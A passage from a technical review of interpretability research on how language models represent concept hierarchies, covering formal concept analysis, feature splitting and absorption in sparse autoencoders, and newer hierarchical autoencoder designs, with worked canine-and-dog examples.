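S_A and S_B are the sums of the entries in the two profiles, and cos(A, B) is the cosine between the profiles. Swapping A and B doesn't change the cosine, so the concept with the larger sum always comes out as the more specific one, even if it lacks the other's attributes.

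This could still work reasonably well, because specific concepts tend to have more attributes than general ones, and a suitable cut-off can separate scores that differ only slightly. But if the experiments used the formula as published, an F1 score of 77.1% is weaker evidence of inclusion than it appears. It could largely reflect how many attributes a concept has and how similar the two concepts are. Comparing the score with these two simpler measures would show whether it does.

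### The meet of a horse and a zebra

Xiong also tested meets and joins, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of how to compute them. Its definition of a meet is the region that satisfies the attributes of both concepts, which agrees with formal concept analysis. The formula for graded profiles, however, takes the smaller of the two values for each attribute:

meet: min{π_A(m), π_B(m)}

join: max{π_A(m), π_B(m)}

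The formulas for meet and join give the wrong answers for the four animals. In the order canine, fish, pet, the profile of "canine" is (1, 0, 0) and that of "pet" is (0, 0, 1). Taking the minimum gives (0, 0, 0), which requires no attributes and so describes all four animals. Taking the maximum gives (1, 0, 1), which describes the dog. The two formulas are therefore swapped for lists of attributes. An appendix to the same paper correctly assigns the shared attributes to the join, which confirms the error.

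Taking the minimum would be right for degrees of membership. If the dog is a canine to degree 0.9 and a pet to degree 0.8, it makes sense to say it is both to degree 0.8. The formula may result from mistakenly applying this rule to attributes instead of members.

The published examples mostly follow the definition rather than the formula. For dog and wolf, the highest-ranked joins include "predator", "animal" and "canine", while the meets include "hound", "terrier" and "beagle". The experiments may therefore have used the correct operations.

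The meets that Xiong's method returned are not intersections. For horse and zebra, it returned "horse", "pony", "stallion" and seven other words for horses. A pony is not a zebra, and since no ordinary animal is both a horse and a zebra, the correct meet is the empty concept. For carrot and parsnip, the list included "radish" and "beet", which are neither. For eagle and falcon, it included "bird of prey", which is more general than both and would be a reasonable join. Xiong describes such results as refined category intersections, but a search for words similar to either input could produce much the same lists.

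The joins are more convincing, though they also include words that are only related to the inputs. For example, the list for dog and wolf includes "pet", and the one for sparrow and robin includes "chirp" and "nest".

Xiong also scored the method on 200 pairs of concepts from each domain, by how highly it ranked the correct meet and join. It did better than random ranking and than similarity to the average of the two inputs in all five domains. Each pair had to share a descendant, which rules out pairs such as horse and zebra. In a tree, two concepts share a descendant only if one falls under the other. The meet of "canine" and "dog" is "dog", so a method can get such pairs right without combining two categories.

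Most of the pairs may have been of this kind, because WordNet is nearly a tree. A tree of 7,342 animals has 7,341 links from child to parent. Xiong's dataset lists 7,473 links, so if these are all direct, fewer than 2% of the animals can have a second parent. For cognition, the limit is about 7%. A model whose categories formed a perfect tree would agree with most of the reference hierarchy, so high scores cannot show that a model's categories overlap.

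A better test would focus on exceptions such as "dog", which has two parents, "canine" and "domestic animal". If the model represents this overlap, "dog" should fall in the regions for both parents, and "wolf" only in the region for "canine". Removing the "domestic animal" direction should then change what the model infers about dogs as pets, but not what it infers about them as canines. Xiong suggests steering a model towards the meet of two attributes, but reports no interventions.

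### Why abstract concepts score lower

For Llama 3.1 8B, attribute recovery is at least 80% for animals, plants and food, but only 71.5% for events and 75.0% for cognition. Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B show a similar gap. Xiong conjectures that physical things have attributes people can perceive, such as shape and movement, while the attributes of abstract concepts depend more on the situation and are less directly encoded.

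The amount of data probably doesn't fully explain the differences in scores. There are only 1,009 events from which to learn the directions, but cognition has more concepts than food and still scores lower. The labels could also play a part. It is usually clear whether an animal has fur, but GPT-4o may label the attributes of an event or a belief less consistently. Inconsistent labels lower the score even if the model represents the concept well. Having people label a sample of the same attributes would show how much this matters.

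When Xiong compared Llama 3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the larger models did only modestly better on the physical domains but much better on the abstract ones, which narrowed the gap between the two. The labels were the same for every model, so some of the difficulty must lie in the smaller models' representations, or at least in how closely these agree with GPT-4o. This matters for auditing because many sensitive categories, such as religion, depend on abstract and social attributes rather than visible ones.

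### Overlap in sparse autoencoders

Alternatively, the attributes can come from the model's activations. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied formal concept analysis to sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. The objects were about 169,000 tokens, and the attributes were the latents active on each token. The meet of two latents is then the set of tokens on which both are active, so the meet of a pony latent and a zebra latent cannot include a token on which only the pony latent is active.

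They compared the result with concepts whose hierarchy is certain, the letters and letter sequences at the start of a token. For example, every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s". For each concept, they selected the most specific latent that was active on at least 70% of the concept's tokens. They counted latent A as falling under latent B if B was active on at least 70% of the tokens where A was active.

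Of 58,104 nested pairs of concepts, only 0.8% had latents nested in the same way. In 39%, both concepts had the same latent, and in 29%, neither latent fell under the other. Random subsets of the larger concept failed to nest in only 1.4% of cases, so noise alone does not explain the failures.

Many of these failures involved overlap. The latent for a letter often responded to tokens with that letter near the start, including in second place. Tokens starting with "tw" therefore fit the latents for both "t" and "w", and the method assigned them to "w" because that latent was more specific. An extraction method that allows only one parent would have to make a similar choice. Semantic categories had related problems. For example, the days of the week had their own latents, but most did not fall under the latent for time.

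Zhang and colleagues also looked for links between latents without using labels. They paired each latent with the most specific latent above it. When the upper latent was active on less than 1% of tokens, about 70% of the pairs matched a general category with a specific example of it, such as news media and CNN. But 87% of the lower latents only had a latent above them that was broader than that, which gives little information about what kind of thing they represent.

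They then asked a language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, to describe the meets in words and checked each description on other tokens. The descriptions fitted 31% of the meets well. For example, a latent for forms of "add" and one for verbs to do with sorting overlapped on "add", "insert" and "delete". Other meets had no recognisable meaning, even though their two latents were active together 18 times as often as expected by chance.

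Overlap and nesting between latents may also come from the autoencoder. Zhang and colleagues trained autoencoders on partly overlapping clusters of points in a plane, none of which was the parent of another. The regions for inner clusters still covered 92% to 95% of their outer neighbours, compared with 70% to 73% in the other direction, which made the inner clusters look like parents. In Gemma, the autoencoders' latents mixed first and second letters, but a linear probe on the same activations identified the first letter with 95.8% accuracy. The model may therefore separate the letters more cleanly than the lattice of latents suggests.

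## Why do sparse autoencoders break up parent concepts?

The latents for letters in Gemma 2 2B were almost never nested as the letters themselves were, although a linear probe could read the first letter accurately. The sparsity penalty probably explains part of this. When one concept occurs only together with a more general one, an autoencoder can reduce the penalty by using a single latent for the pair. The general concept's latent then does not activate on some examples of that concept.

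### Splitting

Splitting is the milder problem. A small dictionary may contain one latent for mathematics, while a larger one contains separate latents for algebra and geometry and none for mathematics in general. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024; presented at NeurIPS 2025) gives a simple example from Gemma 2 2B, in which one autoencoder had a latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L".

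To detect splits, a probe is trained on the single most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on. For the letter L, adding the second latent raised the F1 score by about 0.08, well above the 0.03 threshold for a split. N showed no sign of a split, since further latents made almost no difference.

Splitting need not mislead an auditor, because the two L latents are easy to find and together cover the general category. But the category no longer has its own latent, so the auditor has to notice that the two belong together.

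### The latent that misses "short"

Absorption is harder to spot. Chanin and colleagues found a clear case in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2. The autoencoder is for layer 3 and has about 16,000 latents, with an average of 59 active per token. Latent 6510 seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it does not activate on the word "short", even though the model can spell the word and a linear probe classifies it correctly.

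Latent 1085 is active instead. It responds to variants of the word "short", such as "SHORT". Its direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But its activation on "short" is about five times latent 6510's usual activation on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

To test whether the model uses this component, the researchers showed the model examples of words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of "short". They then switched off one latent at a time and measured how far the score for S fell relative to the average score for the other letters. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe's and switched off only the remainder, there was no significant effect. So the model was using the information that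 "short" starts with S, even though the latent that seemed to represent this did not activate.

### Why absorption lowers the penalty

The same thing can happen to "canine" and "dog". Suppose 20% of inputs mention a canine that is not a dog, 10% mention a dog, and the rest mention no canine. Let c and d be perpendicular unit vectors for "canine" and "dog". The activation is then c for a canine that is not a dog and c + d for a dog.

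A faithful dictionary has one latent with direction c and another with direction d. Both have a value of 1 on a dog.

Now change the dog latent's direction to (c + d)/√2, which still has length one. With a value of √2, this latent reconstructs a dog's activations without any help:

√2 × (c + d)/√2 = c + d

The canine latent must then be silent on dogs. The encoder can achieve this by computing h·(c − d), which is 1 for the other canines and 1 − 1 = 0 for dogs. The two codes compare as follows:

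| | Faithful code | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Active on other canines | canine (1) | canine (1) |
| Active on dogs | canine (1) and dog (1) | dog (1.41) |
| Average number of active latents | 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 |
| Average summed activation | 0.4 | 0.2 + 0.1 × √2 ≈ 0.34 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Both codes reconstruct the activations perfectly, so any positive sparsity penalty favours absorption. After absorption, the latent that looks like "canine" represents only canines other than dogs.

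In Chanin and colleagues' proof, the dog latent's direction can grow to c + d, which has length √2, and the summed activation then falls to 0.3. But if directions can have any length, an autoencoder can also cut the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to compensate. Many designs therefore fix the length at one. Absorption still reduces the penalty in these designs, but by less.

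Training can also reach absorption gradually. If the dog latent takes on only a fraction δ of the canine direction, the canine latent has a value of 1 − δ on dogs, and the summed activation on a dog input is

1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

This falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1, so each small step towards absorption lowers the penalty.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed that training produces this result. They trained an autoencoder with four latents on sums of four invented features. When the features occurred independently, it recovered all four. When one feature could occur only together with another, the more general feature's latent stopped activating when both were present, while the two unrelated latents were unaffected. An autoencoder that caps the number of active latents instead of penalising them showed the same pattern, because absorption frees room under the cap for another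 latent.

Partial absorption can occur even when the overlap is imperfect. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent's value dropped to about two thirds of its usual level in cases where both features were present. A strong association between two concepts can therefore distort their latents even if neither is a kind of the other.

In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues attribute splitting and absorption to the lack of any constraint across samples. The canine example fits this explanation, because the objective sums a loss computed separately for each input, and nothing in it rewards using the same latent for what dogs and wolves have in common.

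### How often it happens

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption on first letters, where the correct labels are certain. For each letter, they proceeded in three steps:

1. They trained a linear probe on the activations and selected the latent, or the group of split latents, that best identified the letter.
2. They collected the tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which all the selected latents were silent.
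3. On these tokens, they estimated the effect of switching off each active latent. They counted a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens that the probe correctly assigned to the letter.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some trained for the paper on small Qwen and Llama models. In Gemma Scope, the rate was higher in autoencoders with about 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and higher when fewer latents were active at a time. Both trends fit the derivation. A larger dictionary has room for more latents that respond to a single word, and each of these can absorb a general concept. Stronger pressure to use fewer latents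 increases the benefit of absorption, which lets the general latent stay inactive. The rate also varied widely between letters, but it showed no obvious pattern across layers.

The measured rates are probably too low, because the method misses cases where two latents jointly absorb a concept or where the general latent is still weakly active. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will answer, so switching off latents at the word itself has little effect.

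Allowing more active latents does not solve the problem. When few were active, the first-letter latents seldom activated on the wrong tokens but missed many of the right ones. Allowing more reduced the misses but made the latents activate on the wrong tokens more often. No autoencoder matched the linear probe.

Later tests broadly confirm the effect of width. According to Shi and colleagues, the benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) found that increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 worsened absorption in every design except the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns a series of nested dictionaries. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) notes that Gemma Scope 2, the newer collection for Gemma 3, uses a Matryoshka objective, so absorption rates from the original collection may be too high for it. Rates may also differ for categories of meaning, because a word's first letter has little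 to do with its meaning. Chanin and colleagues did not measure how often a latent for "animal" or "canine" is absorbed.

### Which dictionaries are stable

The canine example shows that absorption gives a lower loss than one faithful dictionary. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives a more general result about which dictionaries can be optimal. The theory keeps the sparsity penalty and unit-length directions, but drops the encoder and gives each input its optimal latent values.

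At an optimum, no small change to the dictionary or the latents' values lowers the objective. For any two latents whose directions are at an angle θ, this requires −cos θ to lie within the range of values that

(z₂ − m) / |z_min − m|

takes on inputs where the first latent is silent. Here z₂ is the second latent's value, m is its average and z_min its minimum. The same condition must hold with the latents swapped.

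In the faithful code, the dog latent has an average of 0.1 and a minimum of 0. It is always inactive when the canine latent is inactive, so the expression can only be −0.1/0.1 = −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, which means the two latents must point in the same direction. But they are perpendicular, so the faithful code cannot be an optimum.

After absorption, the dog latent can be active while the canine latent is inactive, and the expression ranges from −1 to 9. The angle between the two directions is now 45 degrees, so −cos θ is −0.71, which is within that range and meets the condition. With the latents swapped, the range is −1 to 4, which also contains −0.71.

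Dorrell concludes that splitting and absorption both turn a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories, which can be stable. Splitting gives each kind of canine its own latent. Absorption gives only some kinds their own latent and leaves another for "any other canine". An autoencoder's failure to find a hierarchy is therefore little evidence that the model lacks one. The theory rules out only pairs of latents in which the narrower one is never active without the broader one. Zhang and colleagues found nested latents in Gemma, but their 70% threshold for nesting allowed the narrower latent to be active alone on some tokens, so their finding doesn't contradict the theory.

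The theory also implies that splitting has no natural end. If two latents with values a and b are active on an input, their combined contribution has length at most a + b. A single latent pointing along that contribution would therefore incur no more penalty than the pair, and would incur less unless the two directions were the same. With unlimited latents, an optimal dictionary could give each distinct direction in the data its own latent. How finely a dictionary divides animals thus depends partly on its size and the strength of the penalty, and no particular size reveals the model's "true" categories.

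However, splitting cannot always separate a child cleanly from the rest of its parent. Zhang and colleagues point out that a latent with a ReLU is active on one side of a flat boundary. Such a boundary can separate dogs from other canines if the two groups differ along a direction such as d. But if the dogs' activations lay in the middle of the other canines', any latent that was active for all the other canines would also be active for the dogs. The same would be true of any set of latents that must all be active together.

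Dorrell tested the condition on an autoencoder for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. None of 14 million pairs of latents violated it on English Wikipedia or on the kind of web text used to train the autoencoder. Violations did appear on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and most of them looked like hierarchies. For example, a latent for French loan words, rarely active on English text, was active across much of the French text, including wherever a latent for words like "as" was active. An auditor could mistake the two latents for a parent and child. The test supports the theory, but the condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary that passes may still not be optimal.

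### When parent and children merge

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for a different event, the merging of a parent and its children into one direction. In their model, a family of concepts shares a direction v, and each child adds a perpendicular direction r of its own, scaled by α. If k children are present together, the activations are

x = kv + α(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k)

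The cost of a code is its squared reconstruction error plus λ for each active latent. One latent per child reconstructs the input exactly and costs λk. A single latent for the whole family loses the differences between the children and costs α²k + λ. The family latent is cheaper when λ exceeds

λ_c = α²k / (k − 1)

For α = 0.5, this boundary is at 0.5 with two children present and about 0.31 with five. Merging is therefore more likely when the children are similar and when more of them occur together. With only one child present, merging never lowers the loss, because the loss is λ with a latent for that child and α² + λ with a family latent. This may limit how far the result applies to words, since a token such as "dog" usually refers to one kind of animal.

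Neither side of the boundary preserves the hierarchy. Separate child latents amount to splitting, and a family latent erases the children. A dictionary with a latent for v and one for each difference would represent both levels, but it would need k + 1 active latents to reconstruct the input exactly, so it always costs more than the child latents alone. For dogs and wolves, the possible codes are:

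| | Active on a dog | Active on a wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Parent and children kept | canine, dog | canine, wolf |
| Splitting | dog | wolf |
| Absorption of "canine" by "dog" | dog | canine |
| Merging | canine | canine |

The evidence for the boundary is stronger in simulations than in language models. The observed transition was within about 5% of the prediction in all 30 simulated settings, but this test compared the losses of the two codes directly, so it mainly checked the algebra. Autoencoders trained on the simulated data matched the prediction to within one step of the sparsity setting in 12 of 16 cases.

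The researchers tested this on real data, using autoencoders for Pythia-160M and families of words from WordNet. They measured whether the dictionary matched a family's shared direction better than its children's directions. As predicted, this advantage was smaller for families with a higher estimated boundary. On families they had not used to develop the measure, the correlation between the advantage and the estimated boundary was −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11, after controlling for family size. Randomly assembled families did not reproduce these correlations.

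But the measure the researchers had committed to in advance failed, with a correlation of +0.41 when they had required −0.6 or lower. They developed the new measure afterward, with a different version for each layer. Their estimate of the boundary also uses the number of children a family has in WordNet, while the theorem concerns the number present together. The results suggest that one small model's dictionaries reflect word families, but they don't establish that the boundary predicts when a language model's concepts will merge.

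### What an auditor would miss

In the canine example, every input that activates the "canine" latent mentions a canine, so the label would seem correct to anyone who looked only at those inputs. But the latent would not activate on a third of all inputs that mention a canine, and all the inputs it missed would mention a dog.

A category's latent is most likely to fail to activate on the category's best-known members, which are often the ones an auditor cares about most. A member can absorb its category only if it has its own latent, and a dictionary of limited size is more likely to have latents for common or distinctive members. Absorption also reduces the sparsity penalty more when the member is more common. In the example, the reduction is 0.1 × (2 − √2), or about 0.06, and it would double if dogs were twice as common.

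An auditor who infers the hierarchy by checking which latents are active together would also get the wrong result. The "canine" and "dog" latents are never active on the same input, so dogs would appear to be a separate category from canines, as fish are.

Interventions can mislead for the same reason. Suppose an auditor switches off the "canine" latent to test whether a model uses the fact that dogs are canines to infer something else about them. The latent is already off on inputs about dogs, so nothing would change, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the model makes no such inference. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter that Gemma gave for a word by switching off the latent for the old letter and activating the latent for a new one. The edit worked completely on some words and had no effect on others. Absorption could explain some of these failures.

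A linear probe avoids this problem, because dogs and other canines have the same value along c whichever latents are active. An auditor who suspects that "canine" matters can train a probe and look for canines that the latent misses. An auditor without that suspicion could easily overlook the gaps. For example, if a latent that seems to stand for a religious group is inactive on a text, the model may still represent that group through a latent for one of its denominations.

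## Can a hierarchy of concepts be extracted reliably?

After absorption, the autoencoder in the canine example had a latent for canines and another for dogs, but the two were never active together and nothing connected them. To recover such links, some researchers leave the autoencoder as it is and infer a graph based on which latents tend to be active together. Others change the training so that the latents form a hierarchy from the start.

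### Inferring a graph from joint activity

Grandien and colleagues require a child's presence to imply its parent's. To find pairs of latents that fit, they measure how much of the child's activity coincides with the parent's, using a formula from earlier work:

coverage = (sum of the child's values on inputs where both are active) / (sum of the child's values on all inputs)

Suppose the "dog" latent has values of 6, 3 and 0.5 on three images, and its candidate parent, the "canine" latent, is active only on the first two. Coverage is the share of the "dog" latent's total activation that falls on images where "canine" is also active, which here is 9/9.5, or 0.95. It is high even though the parent is inactive on one of the three images, because the "dog" latent is weak on that image. Grandien and colleagues draw a link when coverage reaches 0.9.

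They then clean up the graph by ignoring latents active on fewer than 20 of 500,000 images and dropping small isolated groups. They also remove any latent with more than about 300 children, since such latents are usually active on almost every image and have no specific meaning. Finally, they delete links that a longer path already implies, but a latent can still have several parents.

High coverage does not guarantee that two latents are related in meaning. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from autoencoders for GPT-2 small. One latent was active on about 20% of tokens and had no recognisable meaning, but had perfect coverage of many specific latents. Another responded mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Its apparent children included a latent for political words such as "Republican", because the time latent was also very weakly active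 on those words.

Cao and colleagues therefore add what they call a reconstruction condition. They train a linear probe to tell the tokens that activate the child latent from all other tokens, and treat the probe's direction p as the true direction of the child concept. The score for a link is

min(p·d_child, p·d_parent)

where d_child and d_parent are the two latents' dictionary directions. Both have to point partly towards the child concept for the score to be high. The political latent failed this test, while two more specific time latents passed.

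The condition cannot replace coverage. A latent for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matched the probe for "Monday" better than the time latent did, so selecting by score alone would have given the wrong parent.

The result can also depend on how one trains the probe. In the canine example, the average activation on dogs differs from the average on all other inputs by 0.78c + d. A probe based on averages would point in this direction, which has a cosine of 0.61 with "canine", so it would support the link. But a probe that leaves the widest gap between dogs and everything else would point along d alone, because c does not help separate dogs from wolves. Its cosine with "canine" would be 0, so it would miss the correct link.

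### Nested dictionaries and nested sparsity

A graph built afterwards cannot recover a link if absorption has already silenced the parent. Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, try to prevent this during training. In the version with nested dictionaries, which Bussmann and colleagues proposed in 2025, the first few latents have to reconstruct the activations by themselves, then a larger set that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. The training objective adds up the errors:

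‖h − ĥ₁‖² + ‖h − ĥ₂‖² + … + ‖h − ĥ_L‖²

where ĥ₁ uses only the smallest set and ĥ_L uses every latent. Grandien and colleagues used six sets, with 96 latents in the smallest and 6,144 in the largest.

Suppose the "canine" latent is in the smallest set and the "dog" latent is only in a larger one. If the canine latent does not activate on dogs, the smallest set reconstructs nothing for a dog, and its squared error is ‖c + d‖² = 2. If the canine latent activates, the error is only ‖d‖² = 1. Absorption still reduces the number of active latents, but it now increases the smallest set's reconstruction error.

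Nesting introduces its own distortion. The smallest set has no separate latent for dogs, and a third of the canines in the example are dogs, so the single direction that best fits all canines tilts about 22 degrees from c towards d. The general latent would therefore respond more strongly to dogs than to wolves. The errors of the larger sets counteract this tilt but may not remove it.

According to Cao and colleagues, Bussmann's team showed that the nested Matryoshka design recovers both parent and child concepts from synthetic data without absorption. On Gemma-2-2B, Jin and colleagues also found less splitting and absorption with Matryoshka than with the other designs they tested, but it was the only one whose reconstructions made the language model's predictions noticeably worse. In Grandien and colleagues' tests, the effect on reconstruction varied between image models. The nested dictionary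 left 10.7% of the variance unexplained on one model, compared with 11.0% for an ordinary autoencoder, and 22.2% on another, compared with 20.3%.

The version with nested sparsity keeps a single dictionary but varies how many latents may be active. During training, it reconstructs each input from its 64 strongest latents, then from its 128 strongest, and so on until all 6,144 may contribute. Errors count for more when fewer latents are allowed. When many are allowed, turning off "canine" to make room for another latent has no benefit, which may be why this version keeps more parents active alongside their children.

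### Explaining what is left over

Matching pursuit changes how the autoencoder chooses its latents. An ordinary encoder computes all their values at once. A matching pursuit encoder picks the latent that best fits the activations, subtracts its contribution, and then looks for the latent that best fits the remainder:

r ← r − (d·r)d

Here r starts as the full activation vector h, and d is the direction of the latent chosen at each step. After the subtraction, r is perpendicular to d, which suits a hierarchy whose levels are perpendicular. With separate latents for "canine" and "dog", the encoder could explain part of a dog's activation with the "canine" latent first, then the rest with the "dog" latent.

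But this doesn't prevent absorption. If the dictionary contains the absorbed direction (c + d)/√2, that latent fits a dog input better than c does and leaves no remainder, so the encoder never selects "canine" for that input.

The results for matching pursuit are mixed. Cao and colleagues report that its developers recovered a hierarchy from synthetic data that a Matryoshka autoencoder could not fully reconstruct. On GPT-2 small, however, they found that matching pursuit gave the most accurate reconstructions of all the designs but showed more splitting and absorption than an ordinary autoencoder. A method can therefore reconstruct activations accurately without producing latents that form a hierarchy.

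### Giving each latent a parent

Two other designs write the links into the autoencoder itself. H-SAE, the architecture proposed in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, takes up Park and colleagues' finding that a child's vector is the parent's vector plus a perpendicular step. It has one autoencoder for general concepts, and attaches a small autoencoder to each of its latents for the more specific ones:

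ĥ = sum over active parents j of [z_j d_j + U_j S_j(V_j h)]

V_j projects the activations into a low-dimensional space, S_j is the small autoencoder, and U_j projects the result back. The small autoencoder runs only if its parent is active, and only one of its latents can be active at a time. The objective also includes the reconstruction error using the parents alone, with a weight of 0.1, so that the parents have to carry meaning themselves. Another penalty discourages parents from duplicating one another.

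The researchers trained H-SAEs on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, taken from Wikipedia articles in many languages. Compared with an ordinary autoencoder, the H-SAEs had better reconstruction and less first-letter absorption, and absorption grew more slowly with width. Their latents were also somewhat less tied to particular languages. The researchers listed the eight strongest latents for an English sentence and the eight strongest for its French translation. On average, 8.4 latents appeared in only one of the two lists, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary autoencoder.

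In some of the published examples, the lower-level latents are related to their parent but aren't kinds of it. A latent for marriage has latents for engagement and divorce beneath it, and one for the San Francisco Bay Area has a latent for Stanford. The small autoencoder helps reconstruct text about the parent's subject, but its training objective doesn't require its latents to be kinds of the parent.

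Tree SAE, which Cao and colleagues published in May 2026, allows more than two levels and changes the tree during training. It sets a child latent's value to zero unless its parent is active, and sums the reconstruction errors level by level, as a nested dictionary does. Periodically, it moves unused latents to parents whose inputs still have large errors.

Such a gate penalizes complete absorption. If "canine" did not activate on dogs, "dog" could not activate either, and the autoencoder could not reconstruct them. But a value of 0.01 for "canine" is enough to open the gate, so a dictionary could satisfy the rule while the parent contributed almost nothing. The level-by-level error discourages this, because the top level has to reconstruct dogs on its own. Cao and colleagues show for a simplified case with two latents that training then gives either a parent that helps to reconstruct the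 child concept or a parent that has learned the child concept itself, and the second outcome would not be a hierarchy.

Cao and colleagues tested the design on GPT-2 small by sampling 100 parents from each autoencoder and checking whether parent and child were both among the five latents closest to the probe for the child. Tree SAEs produced substantially more passing pairs than the Matryoshka, matching pursuit and ordinary autoencoders, and had similar absorption and splitting to Matryoshka. But the gate guarantees coverage, and they chose the objective to satisfy the reconstruction condition, so the test mainly shows that training worked as intended. They acknowledge that some pairs still fail and that the rigid structure leaves more latents permanently inactive.

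### Comparing activations across samples

Jin and colleagues leave the dictionary flat and add a penalty that links different inputs. For each latent i, they find the latent j with the most similar direction and add

ρ² (‖Z_i‖ + ‖Z_j‖)

to the objective. Z_i lists latent i's values across a batch of inputs, and ‖Z_i‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The weight ρ is the cosine between the two directions, or zero if the cosine is negative.

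A batch of ten inputs from the canine example shows what this changes. Two mention other canines, one mentions a dog, and seven mention neither:

| | Faithful code | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Values of "canine" | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Values of "dog" | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1.41 |
| Sum of all values | 4 | 3.41 |
| ‖Z_canine‖ + ‖Z_dog‖ | 1.73 + 1 = 2.73 | 1.41 + 1.41 = 2.83 |
| ρ² | 0 | 0.5 |
| New penalty | 0 | 1.41 |

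The new penalty favours the faithful code because absorption makes the two directions similar and spreads "canine" over two latents. The usual penalty on the sum of all values does not favour that code.

The sum of the norms alone would not be enough, because in this example it falls until the dog latent has taken over about 41% of the canine direction, and only then rises. Jin and colleagues' theoretical guarantee has the same limitation. Its condition held in 88.1% of the 4,555 cases of absorption they checked. In the example, the weight ρ² removes the problem because the full penalty is lowest when there is no absorption.

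On Gemma-2-2B, the penalty reduced absorption and splitting without harming reconstruction, though Matryoshka still had less of both. The penalty does not identify parents, so an auditor would still need to build a graph from the result. It could also push apart latents that are similar because their concepts are related. Jin and colleagues warn that it may suppress distinct concepts whose directions overlap moderately, and siblings such as "mammal" and "bird" can overlap because they share a parent.

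### Choosing a whole set of parents

Tree SAE allows only one parent per latent, so it has to file the dog under either "canine" or "pet". Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, a paper from September, propose an adaptive graph SAE in which a latent can have no parent, one or several. They judge each possible set of parents as a whole instead of adding one link at a time. A set P has to meet three conditions:

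- All the parents in P are active on most inputs where the child is active.
- Their combined contribution resembles the child's, and does so clearly better than that of a smaller or different set.
- Adding the child to the parents reduces the reconstruction error, which excludes children that merely duplicate their parents.

Training then alternates between choosing the graph and improving the dictionary. One step reverses absorption by splitting the child's direction into a part that its parents can supply and a remainder. In the canine example, the absorbed dog latent has direction (c + d)/√2 and value √2. The split replaces it with the faithful code, which has a value of 1 for "canine" and 1 for a new "dog" direction d.

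This repair requires the link to be in the graph already, but after complete absorption the pair fails the coverage condition. The method may therefore work mainly on partial absorption. When applied to a fully trained autoencoder, one round of the repair reduced the share of cases with full absorption from 38.9% to 27.6%.

The resemblance condition causes a different problem. Its published formula is

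1 − (average of ‖z_child d_child − Σ z_p d_p‖²) / (average of ‖z_child d_child‖²)

where the sum runs over the parents, and the averages cover inputs on which the child is active. In the faithful code, the dog latent contributes d and the canine latent contributes c, so the score is 1 − 2/1 = −1. The correct link fails because the two contributions are perpendicular. The score becomes positive only once the dog latent has taken over more than a third of the canine direction. Taken literally, the condition favours links in which the child still carries part of its parents' meaning, and would reject links with the perpendicular steps that Park and colleagues describe.

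The method nevertheless recovered the full graph in a simulation with known links. Shen and colleagues simulated 24 features: eight with no parent, eight with one and eight with two. The adaptive graph SAE found the correct parents for all 24 and rejected 32 deliberately misleading alternatives. Tree SAE found the correct parent for only two of the eight features that had one. Either the simulated child features had directions that overlapped with their parents', or the experiments departed from the published formula.

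On layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, about 65% of the 30,720 latents had no links in the final graph. Of the latents with parents, 24% had more than one. For example, a latent for references to appellants, the people who bring an appeal, has three parents, which respond to appellate language, forms of the word "appeal" and the parties in a lawsuit. All three parents were active on 442 of the child's 484 tokens. The child was active on 442 of the 448 tokens where all three parents were active, so it is very nearly their meet in the sense of formal concept analysis.

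Shen and colleagues compared their links with those from other methods, using three tests on new text. One checked whether a link still predicted activity, one whether the child added something to the reconstruction, and one whether a language model judged the link meaningful from short descriptions of the latents:

| | Absorption (%) | Single-parent links judged meaningful (%) | All links passing all three tests (%) |
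|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive graph SAE | 9.2 | 76.9 | 69.6 |
| Ordinary SAE, graph built afterwards | 51.4 | 69.1 | 40.6 |
| Matryoshka, graph built afterwards | 12.7 | 30.4 | 25.4 |
| Tree SAE | 5.1 | 23.3 | 18.8 |

Of the three tests, the judgements of meaning are the most independent of the adaptive method, because the other two resemble the conditions it uses to choose its graph. By this measure, the adaptive method led an ordinary autoencoder by only about eight points on single-parent links. Tree SAE had the least absorption but also the fewest meaningful links, so the links need to be checked directly even when absorption is low. Cao and colleagues reported a much better result for Tree SAE. The two teams used different language models and different tests, and nobody has yet established which difference explains the gap.

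### An independent comparison

Grandien and colleagues, whose comparison appeared in June 2026, had not developed any of the designs they tested. They first set out what a good hierarchy should satisfy and then measured it without using a reference taxonomy. As a basis, they score how alike the images are that activate a latent:

s = Σ a(x)a(y) sim(x, y) / Σ a(x)a(y)

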